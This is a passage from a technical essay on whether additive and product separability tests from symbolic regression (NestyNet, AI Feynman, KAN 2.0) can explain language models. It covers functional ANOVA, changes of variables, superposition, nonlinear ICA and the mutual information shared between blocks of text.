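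*NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the check for zeros in the Hessian becomes unreliable when its entries have errors of about 10 percent. In a Hessian with typical entries around 1 and errors of 0.1, a pair of inputs that doesn't interact may show 0.1, and a pair with a true interaction of 0.1 may show 0. With a strict threshold, the program counts the first pair as interacting and misses a split, while with a loose one it overlooks the second pair's interaction and accepts a split that isn't there.

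Whether the tests more often miss real structure or find false structure depends on the source of the error. Udrescu and colleagues argued that noise in the fit usually hides structure instead of creating it, since random disturbances rarely cancel a real interaction. But the half-trained networks in KAN 2.0 had more structure than the formula they were learning, because an underfitted network tends to be simpler than its target. A missed split wastes some of a physicist's time, but a false split is more dangerous for an inspector, who may conclude that two groups of inputs can't combine to cause harm when they can.

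### A surrogate built for accurate derivatives

NestyNet is an attempt to remove the error at its source. Its basic layer is a sum of soft hinges. Each hinge is nearly flat on one side of a boundary, rises in a nearly straight line on the other, and bends smoothly in between:

f(x) = Σₛ aₛ log(1 + exp(Kₛ·x + bₛ)).

Here s numbers the hinges, Kₛ sets a hinge's direction and steepness, bₛ its position and aₛ its weight. The mixed second derivative for inputs i and j is then

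∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ = Σₛ aₛ gₛ(1 − gₛ) KₛᵢKₛⱼ,

where gₛ goes from 0 to 1 across the bend. For symbolic regression, Ibata and his co-authors stack two such layers, with n + 2 numbers between them for n inputs.

NestyNet's derivatives are more accurate mainly because it fits the function better. Its optimizer (Levenberg–Marquardt) uses the curvature of the error landscape to choose each step, and another procedure adds hinges where error remains. The closed formula saves computing time but matters less for accuracy, because automatic differentiation already gives exact derivatives of an ordinary network. Those derivatives are still off from the target's because the network fits the target slightly wrong. The overall curvature of NestyNet's fitted surrogates was also close to the target's, exceeding it by less than 10 percent on 119 of the 120 AI Feynman equations. Ordinary networks exceeded it by more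 than 10 percent on 25 equations, once by a factor of 3.3.

The ordinary networks had two hidden layers of 64 units. They were trained first with Adam, the usual optimizer in deep learning, and then refined with L-BFGS, which also uses curvature. The table gives the median factor by which NestyNet reduced the error.

| Quantity | Compared with Adam | Compared with Adam, then L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|
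| Function values | 2,100 | 540 |
| First derivatives | 1,400 | 450 |
| Second derivatives | 780 | 250 |

These gains are large, although a bigger ordinary network might have narrowed them. They also shrink as inputs are added. For mixed second derivatives, which separability tests need, the median gain over the refined networks was 481 on formulas with two to four inputs and 267 on formulas with five or more.

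With this surrogate and a tolerance of 0.001 on the mixed-derivative test, Ibata and colleagues recovered all 120 equations from noiseless data, using 2,000 training points and 2,000 validation points per equation. This was the first reported perfect score on this set as standardized by SRBench, a benchmark for symbolic regression programs. The program also received the physical units of every variable, which rule out many candidate formulas. Better derivatives therefore fix the tests, at least for clean data and few variables.

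Noise brings the difficulty back. The next table gives noise as a percentage of the output's standard deviation, and its ranges cover three ways of choosing among candidate formulas.

| Noise | Equations recovered, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| None | 120 |
| 0.1% | 103–110 |
| 1% | 89–94 |
| 10% | 54–62 |

In an earlier test of the same kind, Udrescu and his co-authors ran AI Feynman and AI Feynman 2.0 on 100 formulas with noise at successive powers of ten. AI Feynman tolerated noise of 0.01 on 39 formulas and 0.1 on none, while AI Feynman 2.0 tolerated 0.1 on 73. These results can't be used to rank AI Feynman 2.0 against NestyNet, because the two tests use different formulas and scale the noise differently.

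### Real structure that a derivative test missed

An experiment in the same NestyNet paper, using 945 measurements from 48 galaxies, distinguishes a failed test from a lack of structure. The inputs are the accelerations due to a galaxy's gas and to the stars in its disk, and the output is the observed acceleration. Astronomers already had good evidence that the two inputs act through one weighted sum.

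As a control, the researchers kept the real inputs and replaced the outputs with values from a law that contained such a sum exactly. The derivative-based symmetry test detected the symmetry with a signal five times the level required for acceptance. When they added scatter of about 30 percent, similar to that in the real data, the signal vanished and the program did not report the symmetry, even though the underlying law still contained it.

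A cruder approach worked on the real data. The researchers tried different weights for the sum, fitted a single curve for each, and chose the weight whose points fell closest to its curve. They fitted this law to 34 galaxies and used it to predict the other 14, with a typical error of about 35 percent. A network free to use the two inputs in any way had a typical error of a factor of 4.5 on the same galaxies. Combining the inputs into one quantity therefore improved prediction greatly, even though the noise was far too strong for the derivative test. This is a serious problem for the view that only exact structure is worth finding.

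### Wider tests and very small noise

*Deep Divide-and-Reduce in Symbolic Regression* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the tests to groups that share inputs. In x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, for instance, x₂ belongs to both terms. Holding x₂ fixed and running the rectangle check on x₁ and x₃ gives a mismatch of zero, so the function splits into two overlapping parts.

They also handle a product with a constant added, f = g × h + c, where the factors may share other inputs. (The first AI Feynman program had a simpler test for products with a constant.) Four values are enough to recover the constant. Write f₁₁, f₁₂, f₂₁ and f₂₂ for the corners of a rectangle, with the first subscript for x and the second for y. Then

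c = f₂₂ − (f₂₂ − f₂₁)(f₂₂ − f₁₂) / (f₂₂ − f₁₂ − f₂₁ + f₁₁).

For f = xy + 3, with x equal to 1 or 2 and y equal to 1 or 4, the values of f at the corners are 4, 7, 5 and 11. The formula gives c = 11 − (6 × 4)/3 = 3. The program accepts the structure only if c stays the same when the other inputs change.

The paper states as a theorem that if one part of a function uses only inputs that the other part also uses, there are infinitely many ways to divide the function between them. For example, xy + y² is xy plus y², but it is also (xy + 5y) plus (y² − 5y), because any function of y can move from one part to the other. Functions of the shared inputs can move between two overlapping groups in the same way, so a tree may show correctly which inputs belong together while the function at each branch remains arbitrary. NestyNet's program removes this ambiguity by convention, for instance by requiring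 one part to be zero when certain inputs are at their median values.

In the main experiments, Deng and colleagues took values and derivatives directly from the true formulas. Those experiments show that their method covers more cases than AI Feynman's rules, but not whether it tolerates errors. To test that, they added noise and estimated derivatives from differences between nearby points. The number of formulas their method failed to decompose, out of roughly 180, rose from 23 without noise to 37 with noise of 10⁻⁷, 66 with 10⁻⁶ and 113 with 10⁻⁵. For AI Feynman's rules, it rose from 41 to 141.

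Noise of one part in 100,000 caused failure on most of the formulas, but much of the damage probably comes from the way derivatives were estimated. The slopes were computed from points 10⁻⁵ apart, so an error of 10⁻⁵ in the values becomes an error of about 1 in the slope. A rectangle check compares four values without dividing, so with sides of 0.5 the same noise would produce a mismatch of at most 4 × 10⁻⁵. For a true sum, the rectangle can be as large as the data allow. The symmetry and generalized-separability tests, which nested trees depend on, can't avoid the problem this way because they use the direction of a gradient or a ratio of slopes.

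### Choosing a threshold

In practice, no program insists on an exact zero. Deng's team divides the mismatch by the largest term in the calculation and accepts anything below 0.01. AI Feynman 2.0 tests for generalized separability with the score

S = s₁₂² / (|s₁₁s₂₂| + s₁₂²),

where s is the logarithm of the ratio of partial derivatives and the subscripts stand for second derivatives. The program accepts if the median score over the data is below 0.1. At a point where S = 0.1, the mixed derivative is a third of the geometric mean of the other two, which is hardly zero. And because the criterion is a median, almost half the points can have higher scores.

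The authors chose 0.1 because it worked well in their trials. But they disliked such cutoffs and replaced most of them with a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Their program measures both in bits. The complexity of mv²/2 is about 13.6 bits: 12 for six symbols drawn from a set of four (m, v, × and /), and 1.6 for the number 2. The inaccuracy is the average number of bits needed to record the remaining errors, so halving a large error saves one bit. The program discards a formula only if another is both simpler and more accurate.

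Given data for kinetic energy, the program kept four formulas, including mv²/2 and Einstein's more complicated expression. A fixed error threshold would only accept or reject mv²/2. The program's list includes it as the most accurate formula of its length, and a reader can decide whether its errors matter. This suits approximate structure much better, but the program does it only for candidate formulas and still chooses decompositions greedily.

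### A thousand inputs and a small error rate

All the successes so far involve few variables. Of the 120 AI Feynman equations, 85 have four variables or fewer and only five have seven or more. The formulas in the Deep Divide-and-Reduce tests have two to nine variables. An error rate that hardly matters with so few variables can make the method fail when there are many more.

Suppose a test for interaction between two inputs gives false positives at random for 1 percent of the pairs that don't interact. Nine separate inputs have 36 pairs, so there is a 70 percent chance of no false positives. A thousand separate inputs have 499,500 pairs and about 5,000 false positives, which link each input to about ten others. Since the pairwise procedure puts every chain of linked inputs into one group, practically all 1,000 inputs end up together, even if the function is a sum of 1,000 separate parts.

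Random graph theory predicts that a giant group forms when inputs average more than one false link each. For 1,000 inputs, that means a false-link rate above about 1 in 1,000. At half that rate, only small clusters form, while at twice that rate, about 80 percent of the inputs belong to the giant group.

The false-link rate must be even lower when the inputs form true groups, because one false link merges two whole groups. If 1,000 inputs form 100 groups of ten, each group has 9,900 pairs that connect it to the others, and the tipping point falls to about 1 in 10,000. If they form two groups of 500, there are 250,000 pairs across the split and a single false link hides it, so even a rate of one in a million would hide it 22 percent of the time.

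Mistakes also build up through the levels of a tree. A binary tree on seven inputs has six junctions, so if the program gets each one right with 99 percent probability, independently of the others, the whole tree is right 94 percent of the time. A tree on 1,000 inputs has 999 junctions, and the chance that all of them are right is about 1 in 23,000. If this tree is balanced, the path from one input to the root passes through about ten junctions and is fully correct 90 percent of the time. Assuming independence is optimistic, since a wrong group near the tips becomes an input to the tests above it.

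Numerical errors can also grow as they move up the tree. Squaring a quantity doubles a small percentage error. In the eight-variable function from KAN 2.0, a 1 percent error in the innermost sums, such as x₁² + x₂², becomes 2 percent after one squaring and 4 percent after the next. After ten squarings, the result would be off by a factor of more than 20,000. A square root halves a small percentage error, so the growth depends on the functions at the junctions. NestyNet's program also limits these errors by refitting candidate trees to the data before accepting a change.

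Random errors are easy to reduce, even though these calculations make the required accuracy seem hopeless. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, a threshold of 2.6 standard errors produces false links for 1 percent of pairs, and a threshold of five standard errors produces them for fewer than one in a million. Taking four times as many measurements halves the standard error, so the same threshold goes from 2.6 standard errors to 5.2.

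A surrogate's errors don't average out like this, because they are fixed features of the fitted network. If the network has a spurious ripple between two inputs, more measurements only make it clearer that the ripple is there. The argument that the tests break on approximate structure is therefore strong for anyone who starts from a table of data, and better surrogates such as NestyNet are the right response.

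### When the network is the function

Testing a language model requires no surrogate, because the network itself is what we want to explain. Anyone with the weights can compute its logits and their derivatives directly. If a logit contains a ripple like ε sin((x + y)/ε), that ripple is part of the model, and a test that detects it is correct.

Rounding is the only remaining source of numerical error, and it is easy to control. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that developers often use to run models, numbers between 16 and 32 come in steps of 0.125, so rounding four logits of that size can produce a mismatch of up to 0.25 where there is no interaction. In 32-bit arithmetic, the steps are about 65,000 times smaller.

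The difficulty with language models is that their interactions are small but real, not that their derivatives are inaccurate, so much of the recent progress on derivative accuracy doesn't address it. The attention mechanism, which moves information between positions in the text, divides a fixed total weight among tokens, so increasing one token's weight reduces the weight left for the others. More measurements can't remove such effects, and a threshold of zero would leave all the tokens in one group.

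Raising the threshold removes links, but each pair the program ignores adds to the tree's error. Suppose each of the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 inputs contributes an interaction of 0.001 logits, and the program ignores them all. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 0.7 logits, enough to double the odds of a token. If they all have the same sign, they add up to about 500 logits. The tree's error depends on the total effect of everything its splits leave out, which a threshold for single pairs doesn't determine.

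### Measuring how nearly a function separates

Statisticians have a standard way to measure this total, called functional analysis of variance, or functional ANOVA. For a split into groups A and B, it writes any function as

f = f₀ + f_A(A) + f_B(B) + f_AB(A, B).

The constant f₀ is the average output. The term f_A is the average output for a given setting of A, minus f₀, and f_B is the same for B. The last term, f_AB, is whatever remains, which is the interaction between the groups. If A and B vary independently, the three varying terms are uncorrelated and their variances add:

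V = V_A + V_B + V_AB.

Dropping f_AB leaves the additive function with the smallest mean squared error, and that error is V_AB. V_AB/V is the share of the output's variance that the split loses, and it is zero for an exact sum. V_A/V and V_B/V are called Sobol indices. Each group also has a total Sobol index, which includes its interaction with the other group.

Take f = x + y + 0.2xy, where x and y are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The mixed derivative is 0.2 everywhere, so an exact test rejects the split. The variances of the three terms are 1, 1 and 0.04, so treating the function as a sum loses about 2 percent of its variance. The minimum-cut calculation used variances of this kind as link weights.

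The rectangle check already contains what one needs to estimate the loss. Draw two random settings, a and a′, for group A, and two, b and b′, for group B. Compute the mismatch

D = f(a, b) − f(a, b′) − f(a′, b) + f(a′, b′).

The constant and the separate effects cancel, leaving four values of f_AB. The average of D² over many random rectangles is 4V_AB. In the example, D = 0.2(x − x′)(y − y′), and the average of D² is 0.04 × 2 × 2 = 0.16, which is four times the V_AB of 0.04. The calculation uses no derivatives, and the number of rectangles doesn't depend directly on the number of inputs. If the mismatches follow a bell curve, 1,000 rectangles, which take 4,000 runs of the model, are enough to estimate V_AB to within about 5 percent of its value.

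This also makes the total error easy to calculate when all the inputs are independent, because the losses from successive additive splits add. If a tree has 999 splits and each loses 0.01 percent of the total variance, the tree loses about 10 percent, whereas an exact test would reject every split. For products, the same calculation uses log|f|, and for sums inside an outer function, it requires estimating that function first. Generalized symmetry is harder, because one must find the best shared quantity before measuring what it fails to capture.

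No single loss of accuracy is the correct one to accept. The trade-off in AI Feynman 2.0 suggests listing trees that range from a single junction, which loses nothing, to a complete separation, which loses the most. The list omits any tree if another is both simpler and more accurate. Approximate structure then no longer breaks the method. But the list is useful only if it includes a tree that is much simpler than the model and still reasonably accurate, and no choice of threshold can create one.

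The measure depends on which inputs one samples. If x and y in the example have mean 5 instead of 0, their separate effects become larger and the loss falls from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, although the function is the same. Words in real text also depend on each other, so the variances no longer add cleanly. In the extreme case where x and y are always equal, xy equals x², and one cannot tell from any data whether the effect is an interaction. Drawing words independently makes the variances add again but produces many prompts that nobody would write.

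Averages can also hide rare interactions. Suppose two parts of a prompt together raise a logit by 10, but only on one prompt in a million. This interaction adds about 0.0001 to the logit's variance. If the total variance is 4, a split that ignores the interaction loses only 0.0025 percent of the variance, and 4,000 runs would almost certainly not include such a prompt. An exact split rules out this kind of interaction, but an approximate split does so only with a limit on the largest interaction, which an average doesn't provide.

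## The case that the inputs are the wrong variables

No choice of threshold makes a complicated function simple, but a change of variables sometimes does. The product f = x₁x₂ is not additively separable, because its mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere. Now let u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂. Then u² − v² = 4x₁x₂, so

f = (u² − v²)/4,

which is a u part plus a v part. If x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, a split between them loses all of the function's variance, while a split between u and v loses none. The same change can also do harm. The sum x₁² + 3x₂² becomes u² − uv + v², which is no longer a sum of separate parts.

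The choice of inputs can hide separability in high dimensions too. Any quadratic function of 1,000 inputs, even one in which all 499,500 pairs interact, becomes a sum of 1,000 one-variable functions when the inputs are rotated to align with the eigenvectors of its Hessian. So a language model whose tokens and neurons all interact might still be separable in variables that nobody has tried.

Networks can learn such changes of variables on their own. When Liu and colleagues trained a KAN without multiplication units on the product xy, it learned to compute ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, which they recognized only after some thought.

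### The variables that physics supplies

Physicists rarely run into this problem, because they start with quantities such as mass and velocity that earlier physicists chose because they make laws simple. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) lists three reasons why the functions of physics are simple. The functions are often polynomials of degree two to four, things directly affect only their neighbors, and the laws stay the same wherever the whole system is and whichever way it faces. One of the paper's examples, a quadratic formula for the log-probability of a series of air-pressure readings, has 501,501 coefficients for 1,000 readings. If only successive readings interact, about 2,000 coefficients remain, and if the law is also the same at all times, only three do.

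This simplicity depends on observing the right variables. Lin and colleagues warn that if one instead observes generic functions of them, "the result will generally be a mess". Pixels, for example, are not natural variables for describing dogs. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) raises a related objection to Lin and colleagues' account, arguing that simple laws of physics do not by themselves explain how a network recognizes a dog from pixels.

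Physical variables also have units, so a valid formula can't add a mass to a velocity. Ibata and colleagues estimate that in a typical problem, requiring consistent units may leave fewer than 5 percent of the candidate expressions three levels deep. The numbers in an embedding have no units, and their axes are partly a matter of convention. If someone rotates every embedding and adds a first step to the model that undoes the rotation, the model's outputs stay the same, but a tree over the embedding coordinates may change completely.

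### Tokens as variables

Since tokens are discrete, a researcher can't take derivatives with respect to them and must swap or delete them instead. Swapping is enough for the rectangle check, but deletion changes several inputs at once. Removing "old" from "The old sailor drank the", for example, moves every later word one place to the left. Derivatives with respect to the embeddings avoid both operations, but they measure steps toward points that are not the embedding of any token. The model never trains on such points, and its behavior there may have little to do with how it handles words.

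Generalized symmetry is harder to test, because it is trivially true for discrete inputs. If every possible adjective-noun pair is given its own number, the logit depends on the pair only through that number. A useful test needs a stricter condition, and one option is to compare rankings. Suppose ten phrases that could fill the gap in "The film was ... and critics" are ranked by the logit of "loved" that each produces. If the phrases affect the logit only through a single scale from bad to good, and within each context moving up the scale always raises the logit or always lowers it, then every other context must produce the same ranking or its exact reverse (as might happen after "Nobody thought"). Two unrelated rankings of ten phrases would match in this way only once in 1.8 million cases, so a match is very unlikely to occur by chance.

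Positions in a text cause a different problem, because their roles change from text to text. The third column in a table of physics data always holds the same quantity, but the third word is a noun in "The old sailor drank the" and an adjective in "Yesterday the old sailor drank the". Suppose each adjective interacts only with the noun after it. Positions 2 and 3 then interact in the first text, and positions 3 and 4 in the second. Over a large collection of texts, every position interacts with its neighbor somewhere, so the pairwise procedure puts all positions in one group, even though the interacting words in each text form separate pairs.

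Restricting the test to sentences of one shape avoids this, but the resulting tree covers only that shape. Better variables would describe roles instead of positions. For example, in "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". Whether the answer is the first or second person named depends on whether the giver's name matches the first name. Neither name alone determines this, so the function is inseparable in terms of the names, like a product, but it has only one input if the variable is "the giver is the first person named".

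### Four features in two neurons

A trained network may already have computed variables of this kind, but superposition makes it unlikely that each has its own neuron. For example, a network might use two neurons to represent four text features that raise or lower the logit for "rum".

| The text mentions | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Effect on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a sailor | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| a pirate | −1 | −1 | +1 |
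| a nurse | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| a child | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The activations are the four corners of a rectangle. If the effect were additive in the neurons, it would be −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 at (1, 1), but it is +1. The effect is additive in the features, though, since it equals sailor + pirate − nurse − child. The next layer can compute this effect from the activations n₁ and n₂ as |n₁ + n₂|/2 − |n₁ − n₂|/2.

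The sum and difference of the two neurons therefore separate this function, just as they separate x₁x₂. But sailor and pirate still share one of the new variables. Two neurons provide only two coordinates, so when they encode a dozen features, no linear change of variables can give each feature its own variable.

Storing features this way also makes them interfere with each other. If a text mentions both a sailor and a pirate, their activations cancel, and the logit rises by 0 instead of 2. A nurse and a child cancel in the same way. If each feature appears independently in 1 percent of texts, such clashes occur in about two texts in 10,000. A split into the four features is therefore only approximate, even though they are the right variables, and it loses about 2 percent of the variance.

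Researchers disagree about where a network's meaningful variables are. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) distinguish three views, which place the variables in individual neurons, in linear directions, or in arbitrary nonlinear combinations of activations. They consider most of the evidence for the neuron view indirect. Sparse autoencoders, which try to extract features from activations, rely on the linear view.

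### A change of variables that explains nothing

The belief that better variables exist is hard to refute, and without restrictions it is empty. Suppose researchers may use any smooth, reversible change of variables. Take a point where ∂f/∂x₁ is not zero, and define

y₁ = f(x₁, ..., xₙ), y₂ = x₂, ..., yₙ = xₙ.

Near that point, one can recover the old variables from the new ones by the inverse function theorem, because the matrix of derivatives has determinant ∂f/∂x₁, which is nonzero there. In the new variables, f = y₁, so the function depends on a single input and every split is exact. For x₁x₂ near the point (1, 1), the new variables are y₁ = x₁x₂ and y₂ = x₂, with x₁ = y₁/y₂. Points with zero gradient are hardly an obstacle either. By the Morse lemma, if the Hessian at such a point is invertible, the function near it is the sum of a constant and the squares of new variables, each with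 a plus or minus sign.

In a language model, for example, each logit is a weighted sum of the model's last activations after normalization, so it splits exactly into thousands of additive parts in those variables. But this split describes only the model's last step, which comes after all the computation that relates the words to each other.

Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. Researchers choose a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, then replace one variable's value with its value from another input and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be anything, every algorithm for a task passes this test on every network that solves the task, under fairly mild conditions, such as each layer keeping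 enough information to tell all inputs apart.

They also trained such maps on the task of predicting who receives the mango. Nonlinear maps reached 100 percent accuracy on randomly initialized language models, which can't do the task. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect results at every stage, including before training. These maps failed on names that were not in their training data, which suggests memorization. Linear maps approached perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. This favors linear maps, but not decisively, because they sometimes did better than the model and so may have learned part of the task themselves.

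A similar problem arises in independent component analysis, which tries to recover independent sources, such as voices in a room, from recordings that mix them. Mild assumptions are enough to recover the sources when the mixing is linear, but Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that when it is nonlinear, infinitely many sets of independent variables fit the same data. According to *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021), these solutions have "no trivial relation with each other".

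For example, two independent variables that follow the same bell curve around zero form a round cloud of points. If each point is rotated around the center by an angle that depends on its distance from the center, the cloud looks the same as before. The new coordinates are therefore also independent and follow the same bell curve, but each is a nonlinear mixture of both originals. No amount of data on the cloud can reveal which pair is the true one.

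### Restrictions that give the question an answer

Whether a change of variables can make a function separable is a meaningful question if the change must be linear. Suppose a researcher looks for a linear change that turns 1,000 activations into two additive groups of 500 variables. Each group corresponds to a 500-dimensional set of directions, and choosing both sets gives the researcher 500,000 numbers to adjust. At every test point, the 250,000 mixed derivatives between the groups must be zero. Two points therefore impose as many conditions as there are numbers to adjust, and a function without special structure will generally fail at a third. A linear split that holds at hundreds of points therefore reflects structure in the model.

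Defenders of linear maps can add that a network's layers take weighted sums of activations, so the next layer can use a linear variable directly. Critics reply that some information is stored nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found such cases. A failed linear search would then show only that the model has no linear split.

Another possible restriction is sparsity, meaning that each source affects only some of the observed variables. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) gives conditions under which sparsity makes it possible to recover the sources from nonlinear mixtures. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) calls this one of the first general principles for the problem but acknowledges its practical limits. In language, a feature such as "this text is in French" affects nearly every logit, so sparsity can't hold for all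 features.

Extra information about the data can replace sparsity. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) assumes that some observed label, such as the time of a recording, changes the distributions of the sources strongly and in different ways. With unlimited data, one can then recover each source up to a reversible change of scale. For text, the label could be the genre or the author. The unknown change of scale doesn't matter for a tree, because the function at each branch can undo it.

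Separability can identify the variables if the function has many outputs. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, studied networks that turn a few hidden variables into an image. They proved that if the image is a sum of sufficiently nonlinear parts, each depending on its own block of variables, then any other additive network that produces the same images must use the same blocks. In a picture of two balls, for example, each block is the position of one ball, but the coordinates that describe that position remain arbitrary.

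The straightening trick fails here because one set of variables must split thousands of pixels at once. It is also much weaker on a language model if the same variables must split all the logits. The nonlinearity condition excludes cases like the weighted sum at the end of a language model, which remains a sum under any linear mixing of the activations. The theorem also excludes discrete hidden variables, so it doesn't apply directly to tokens.

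Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) proved in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* that reversible changes within blocks, and reordering of the variables, always preserve the meaning of interventions on whole blocks. In an intervention, a researcher sets a variable to a chosen value. Changes that mix blocks may not preserve that meaning. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, we can replace them with y₁, which is 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 otherwise, and y₂ = x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 then means copying the current value of y₂ into y₁, rather than setting either one to a fixed value. Reversible changes within groups also preserve an additive split, so a search for trees only needs to find the right blocks, not the right coordinates inside them.

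Finding the blocks is difficult even on a small problem. Zaghw and colleagues trained one reference network and ten others on artificial data with two blocks of two variables. Six of the ten failed to reconstruct the data accurately, although the networks' design matched how the data was generated. Edits to a block in the reference network carried over to the other four with a normalized squared error of at most 0.012.

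Interventions alone don't solve the problem, since the unrestricted maps of Sutter and colleagues passed an intervention test on random networks. Anyone who attributes the failure to the choice of variables should therefore specify in advance which maps are allowed, test the result on new kinds of input, and run the same search on an untrained model. Otherwise, a skeptic can fairly object that every failed search becomes a reason to try a richer set of maps.

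### Programs that search for their own variables

Low-dimensional work shows that restricted searches can succeed. The function x₁ × g(x₁x₂/x₃) is not separable in its three inputs, but it becomes a simple product once a program treats x₁x₂/x₃ as a variable. NestyNet's program looks for such compound variables in the gradient. If f depends only on a product of powers, z = x₁^a₁ × ... × xₙ^aₙ, the chain rule gives

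xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ = aᵢ × z × g′(z),

where g is the outer function. The quantities on the left are therefore in the same proportions as the exponents at every point. For sin(x₁²/x₂), these proportions are always 2 to −1. For a weighted sum, the gradient itself keeps the same direction, which is the direction of the weights.

A more general method looks for small movements of the inputs that either leave f unchanged or change it in a simple way. The condition is

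∇f · (Mx + b) = α + βf,

where the matrix M and the vector b describe the movement, and α and β describe the change in f. For x₁x₂, stretching x₁ while shrinking x₂ by the same factor leaves the product unchanged. The equation is linear in its n² + n + 2 unknowns, and each data point supplies one equation, so ordinary linear algebra finds all the solutions. On sin(√2x₀ − x₁), a search restricted to whole-number weights missed the direction by 0.17 radians, while this method found it to within 5 × 10⁻⁷. On a function without any such symmetry, it proposed none. The restriction to simple movements is what allows the method to come back empty-handed.

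Ibata and colleagues also tested just the part of their program that builds compound variables and formulas, leaving out the separability tests. They gave it exact function values and gradients, so errors in a surrogate could not affect the results.

| Input variables | Equations recovered |
|---|---|
| 2 | 15 of 15 |
| 3 | 34 of 37 |
| 4 | 24 of 32 |
| 5 | 13 of 20 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 |

Formulas with more variables also tend to be more complicated, but the decline is steep. The full program solved all of these equations, which suggests that finding variables is much easier when separability tests can break up the problem.

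In KAN 2.0, people supplied most of the new variables. Adding v/c and 1/√(1 − v²/c²) as inputs reduced a network for relativistic mass from five learned curves to two. In a problem about elastic materials, Liu and colleagues guessed that the determinant of a 3 × 3 matrix of inputs would matter, and adding it cut the error from 6 × 10⁻³ to 2 × 10⁻⁴. They also reproduced a change of coordinates that reveals a hidden symmetry of black holes, which took physicists 17 years to find. But they fixed the three space coordinates and specified the symmetry, so the only unknown left was a function of one variable.

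Some of these methods could run on a language model. The symmetry search needs gradients accurate to about one part in 1,000, which are easy to get from the model itself. For 4,000 activations, finding a single weighted sum takes a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix, a routine calculation. The general symmetry equation would have 16 million unknowns, a very large problem but not an exponential one. The greater obstacle is that these programs can propose only sums, products, distances and similar forms from physics, and not variables such as "the giver is the first person named".

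## The case that language itself does not separate

The last explanation is that language itself is the obstacle. The words of a text depend on each other, often over long distances, and a model that predicts text well has to reproduce those dependences. The function would then have no split for an accurate test to detect, even after a perfect search for better variables.

### What independence has to do with splits

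Cut a text into a first block A and a second block B, and let p(A, B) be the probability of the whole text. A language model computes this by multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens. Suppose the logarithm is additively separable:

log p(A, B) = g(A) + h(B), so p(A, B) = e^g(A) × e^h(B).

Adding this up over every possible second block gives p(A) = e^g(A) × H, where H is the sum of e^h(B) over all B. In the same way, p(B) = e^h(B) × G, where G is the sum of e^g(A) over all A. Since all the probabilities together add up to 1, G × H = 1. Multiplying the two results therefore gives

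p(A) × p(B) = p(A, B),

which is the definition of independence. The converse is immediate, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. So the log-probability of a text splits between two blocks only if the first block gives no information about the second.

Hardly any real text is like that, so what matters is how much a separable model loses. Any such model has the form q(A) × r(B). Its average loss, compared with the true probabilities, is the average of log p(A, B) − log q(A) − log r(B), which equals

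I(A; B) + D(p_A, q) + D(p_B, r).

Here I(A; B), the mutual information between the blocks, is the average of log [p(A, B) / (p(A) p(B))]. Each D term measures how far the model is from the true probabilities of one block taken alone. These terms are never negative, and both are zero when q and r match those probabilities. The loss from using the best separable model is therefore exactly the mutual information.

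For example, suppose half of all texts are in English and half in French, and the blocks share nothing except their language. Both blocks are in English with probability 1/2 and both are in French with probability 1/2, while independence would give each case probability 1/4. The mutual information is log₂(2), or one bit, which is what a separable model loses by treating the blocks' languages as independent.

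### How much two blocks of text share

In *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* (2016), Lin and Tegmark measured the mutual information between pairs of symbols at different distances. In a Markov model, where each symbol depends directly only on the last few, this information shrinks exponentially with distance. They found a power law instead, in which every tenfold increase in distance divides the information by the same factor. They concluded that Markov models approximate language poorly.

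*Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (2017) disputed the measurement. According to the paper, one of the same collections of text showed an exponential decline over the first 10 characters and a slow one afterwards, which is easy to mistake for a power law. Using about a billion samples, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found in *Large language models and the entropy of English* that strong correlations in web text fade within 5 to 10 characters, while weak ones follow a power law out to thousands of characters. On Wikipedia, the weak correlations drop off faster beyond about 1,000 characters.

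Correlation between pairs of symbols is a poor guide to how much information whole blocks of text share. *L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that repeats one random token throughout. Any two of its tokens are perfectly correlated at any distance, but its two halves share only the identity of that token, however long the text is.

Chen and colleagues directly estimated the mutual information between two blocks of text. They cut each passage in two and used Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, to compute the log-probability of the second block with and without the first. The estimate is the average increase in log-probability from including the first block. As a check, they also replaced the second block with one from another passage. The passages came from Wikipedia and from books published before 1919.

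The information shared between blocks of a passage grew as a power of the passage's length, over thousands of tokens. For blocks of unequal size, the fitted exponents range from about 0.6 to 0.83, so blocks in a passage ten times as long share roughly four to seven times as much information. At 1,000 tokens, the fitted curves give about 700 bits. Chen and colleagues think the true exponents are higher, because a model that misses some long-range dependencies will underestimate what distant blocks share. Consistent with this, a smaller Llama model gave lower estimates for long passages.

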